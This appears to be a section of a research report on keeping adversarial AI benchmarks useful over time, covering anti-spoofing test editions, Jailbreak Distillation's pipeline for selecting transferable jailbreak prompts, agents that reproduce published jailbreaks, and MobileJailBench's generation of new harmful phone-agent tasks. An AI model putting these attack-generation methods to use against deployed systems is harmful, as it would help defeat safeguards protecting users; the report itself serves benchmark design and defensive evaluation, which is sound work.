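Both baselines accept the new fakes at twice the rate of the retained ones, so the new attacks are about twice as hard to stop. The second winner's 8% error rate on the new attacks is therefore equivalent to about 4% on the old ones, which matches its actual result on the retained fakes. The error rate has fallen by a third, from 6% to 4%.

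Now suppose the retained attacks leaked and the second winner trained on them. It accepts 1% of the retained fakes and still accepts 8% of the new ones. On the retained attacks alone, the error rate has fallen from 6% to 1%. But the baselines still show that the new attacks are only twice as hard, which implies that 8% on the new attacks is equivalent to 4% on the old ones. The gap between 1% and 4% suggests that the link has failed. Without the baselines, the organiser might conclude that the new attacks were eight times as hard as the old ones.

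The calculation assumes that the new attacks are harder by the same factor for every type of detector. This may not hold, since the difficulty of MaryTTS in ASVspoof 5 depended heavily on whether detectors used pre-trained models. The organiser should therefore use several types of baseline and abandon the link if their ratios differ widely. The baselines must also stay unchanged. The retrained baselines in ASVspoof 5 cannot serve as a link, because their results reflect the difficulty of both the training data and the test.

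### How quickly organisers can renew a test

Eighteen teams on three continents spent two and a half years on ASVspoof 5, according to Wang and colleagues. They warn that a detector trained a few months ago may fail against newer speech programs. The 2021 edition was already dated when it appeared, because its synthesis and conversion attacks used technology from before 2020.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes AI agents that read papers about jailbreaks and write working versions of the attacks. The agents reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. The attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 0.26 percentage points, although large errors in opposite directions could cancel out in that average. This method can keep a benchmark up to date with published research, but defenders can read the same papers and prepare for the attacks.

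### Jailbreak Distillation

Automated attacks can also supply new prompts whenever the old ones become known. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, build a test in five steps:

1. Take a list of harmful requests. They used 200 from the HarmBench benchmark.
2. Choose a few development models. They used four small open models: two from the Llama family, one Gemma and one OLMo.
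3. Run existing attack programs on every request against each development model, and collect the resulting prompts.
4. Try each prompt on all four models and count how many it jailbreaks.
5. Keep the 500 prompts with the highest counts, breaking ties at random.

The organiser renews the test by repeating the process with different random choices, attack programs or development models. Every model under test then gets the same prompts, which makes results easier to compare than if an attack program wrote new prompts for each model.

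Zhang and colleagues also tried other ways of selecting prompts. The table shows results on ten models that were not used to build the test. Two models count as distinguishable if the 95% intervals around their attack success rates do not overlap.

| Selection method | Average attack success | Distinguishable pairs of models | Requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
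| Highest counts | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Best prompt for each request, then highest counts | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Selecting the most successful prompts made the test worst at distinguishing models, because most of those prompts worked on most models. Taking the best prompts for each request in turn looks better for comparing models. The 81.8% also does not estimate how often a typical jailbreak works, because the method deliberately discards weaker prompts.

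The selected prompts transferred well to 13 unseen models, which included larger, newer and reasoning models. Ten of the 13 had a higher attack success rate than the average for the development models. Zhang and colleagues report a rate above 60% for every unseen model, but elsewhere they give 7.0% for one version of Llama 3 8B. That version appears to use Circuit Breakers, a defence that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack beat every time. A renewed set of prompts can therefore miss a weakness that an adaptive attacker would find.

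The prompts might be unfairly effective against relatives of the development models. To check, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the test without the Llama models and then without Gemma. Attack success on four related models fell by between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points, so any such bias was small. When they replaced every prompt, only about four of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that rankings can stay largely the same when the prompts are renewed. However, the replacement prompts came from the same requests, attack programs and development models, so a new attack family could change the rankings more.

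Attack success rates are harder to compare across renewals than model rankings. Adding development models and attack programs made the selected prompts more effective, so the attack success rate against a model could rise after a renewal even if the model had not changed.

The method may also miss attacks that only work on capable models. A request in cipher fails against a model that cannot decode it, and Maple and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why encoding attacks had low success in their test. Selecting prompts by their success on four small models would tend to discard such attacks even if they worked on every large model. Adding a large development model would help, but that model should then stay out of the ranking.

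### MobileJailBench and its own expansion

A benchmark can also generate new tests from successful attacks. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that operate a simulated phone with 28 apps. When a jailbreak works, another AI agent studies what happened and proposes a new task that exploits the same weakness in a different way.

Each proposal must pass four reviews before software builds the task. The apps and files it needs must exist, the data must be specific enough to use, the threat must have a plausible victim, and the task must still be harmful without its sensitive wording. The builder then tests the automatic check for success, which must return 0 for an unchanged phone and 1 after the harmful action. A task also needs a recorded run showing that an agent can complete it through the phone's screen. Tasks that pass and are new enough join the next release,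 which then stays fixed.

The check for attack success compares the phone's state before and after the task. Because it doesn't rely on a language model's judgement of harm, later releases can use the same standard, which removes one obstacle to comparing scores.

The process added 50 tasks. Their attacks succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time against Qwen3.5-122B, apparently the model whose weaknesses inspired the tasks, and between 36% and 82% of the time against nine other models. The average for those nine was 62%, compared with 51% on the 70 original tasks that hide harmful instructions in the phone's contents. The two averages may have been measured with different agent software, so the new tasks are not necessarily harder to resist.

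Under the published rule, each new release adds tasks and never removes any. If attacks succeed more often on the new tasks than on the old ones, an unchanged model's overall attack success rate will rise as the benchmark grows. Keeping the old tasks lets readers compare scores across releases, but only if the organisers report results on old and new tasks separately.

A model whose weaknesses were used to build the test is also at a disadvantage in the ranking. MLCommons excludes such models from its test, but mistakenly included one in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues found that this model had helped generate one of the attacks, and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

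### What keeps a benchmark informative

The broadest evidence on how benchmarks age comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They studied 60 text benchmarks for language models, covering subjects such as knowledge, reasoning and coding. A benchmark is saturated, in their definition, when the leading models are close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart. They measure this with

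R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five models are nearly indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, but the trend was not statistically significant in the simple comparison.

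The effect of test size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Akhtar and colleagues reduce this effect, but don't remove it, by using the square root of the number of test items in place of the number itself. If the best and fifth-best scores are 90% and 86%, the index is 0.79 with 1,000 items, which they call high saturation, and 0.09 with 100,000 items, which they call low.

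The formula is reasonable because a larger test can distinguish closer scores, but the finding is weak evidence that enlarging a test slows its ageing. Either way, organisers of an adversarial benchmark should add attack families before they add recordings or prompts.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with hidden test sets, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden test sets, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Saturation also doesn't measure how closely models have been fitted to a test. A hidden test can saturate because models have genuinely improved, and models that have all trained on a public test's answers can still get different scores.

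McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, assume that restricting access helps. They rated 26 benchmarks on how well their organisers guard against 57 possible failures, such as developers running a test without limit. In their scoring, refusing to run tests on demand reduces the likelihood of that failure by 70%, but this figure is an expert judgement rather than a measurement of how long benchmarks lasted. For jailbreak tests, secrecy is probably worthwhile anyway, because Peng and colleagues found that a filter could learn from a single example to stop an attack strategy almost completely.

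### Rules for adding, publishing and retiring attacks

The organiser should set these rules before seeing the results of the current edition:

1. **Add attacks for what they test.** A new attack should work against at least one undefended system and come from a family that the test lacks. Choosing only attacks that beat the current leader would penalise that leader and make the next edition look harder than it is. Any model used to develop or select attacks stays out of the ranking.

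2. **Publish on a schedule.** Suppose each edition has 12 held-out families, four retained and eight new. Afterwards the organiser publishes the four retained families and four of the new ones, and keeps the other four secret for the next edition. No family then serves more than twice, and researchers get eight families to study each time. Jailbreaks are harder to keep secret between editions, so a link between language-model tests should rely mainly on stored open models.

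3. **Publish the link.** Each edition should come with the unchanged baselines' results on retained and new attacks. If the judge has changed, it should also include the old answers scored by the new judge.

4. **Retire attacks from the ranking without deleting them.** An attack should leave the ranking if it leaks, if it contains an accidental cue that the organiser cannot remove, or if it no longer works even on undefended systems. Age alone is not a good reason, as MaryTTS shows. Retired attacks belong in a separate test of known attacks, which would reveal whether newer defences have lost abilities that older ones had.

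Several signs suggest that a whole test is wearing out:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The leading entries' scores are too close to tell apart, even after resampling by family | Too few families, or defences that have mastered the attacks | Add families and bring in adaptive attackers |
| New defences beat old ones on published attacks but not on secret ones | Fitting to the released test | Rank by the secret attacks |
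| Undefended systems stop nearly every attack | Outdated attacks | Replace the attacks |
| The ranking no longer matches results on newly collected data | Unrepresentative attacks or genuine inputs | Find new sources of both |
| A detector that measures one irrelevant feature scores well | A shortcut cue | Correct the data and rescore old entries |

Close scores at the top are not enough reason to discard a test. If the leading defences also stop new families of attacks and hold up against well-funded adaptive attackers, the scores may be close because the defences are good. The organiser can then run the test less often, to check that later versions of the defences are no worse.
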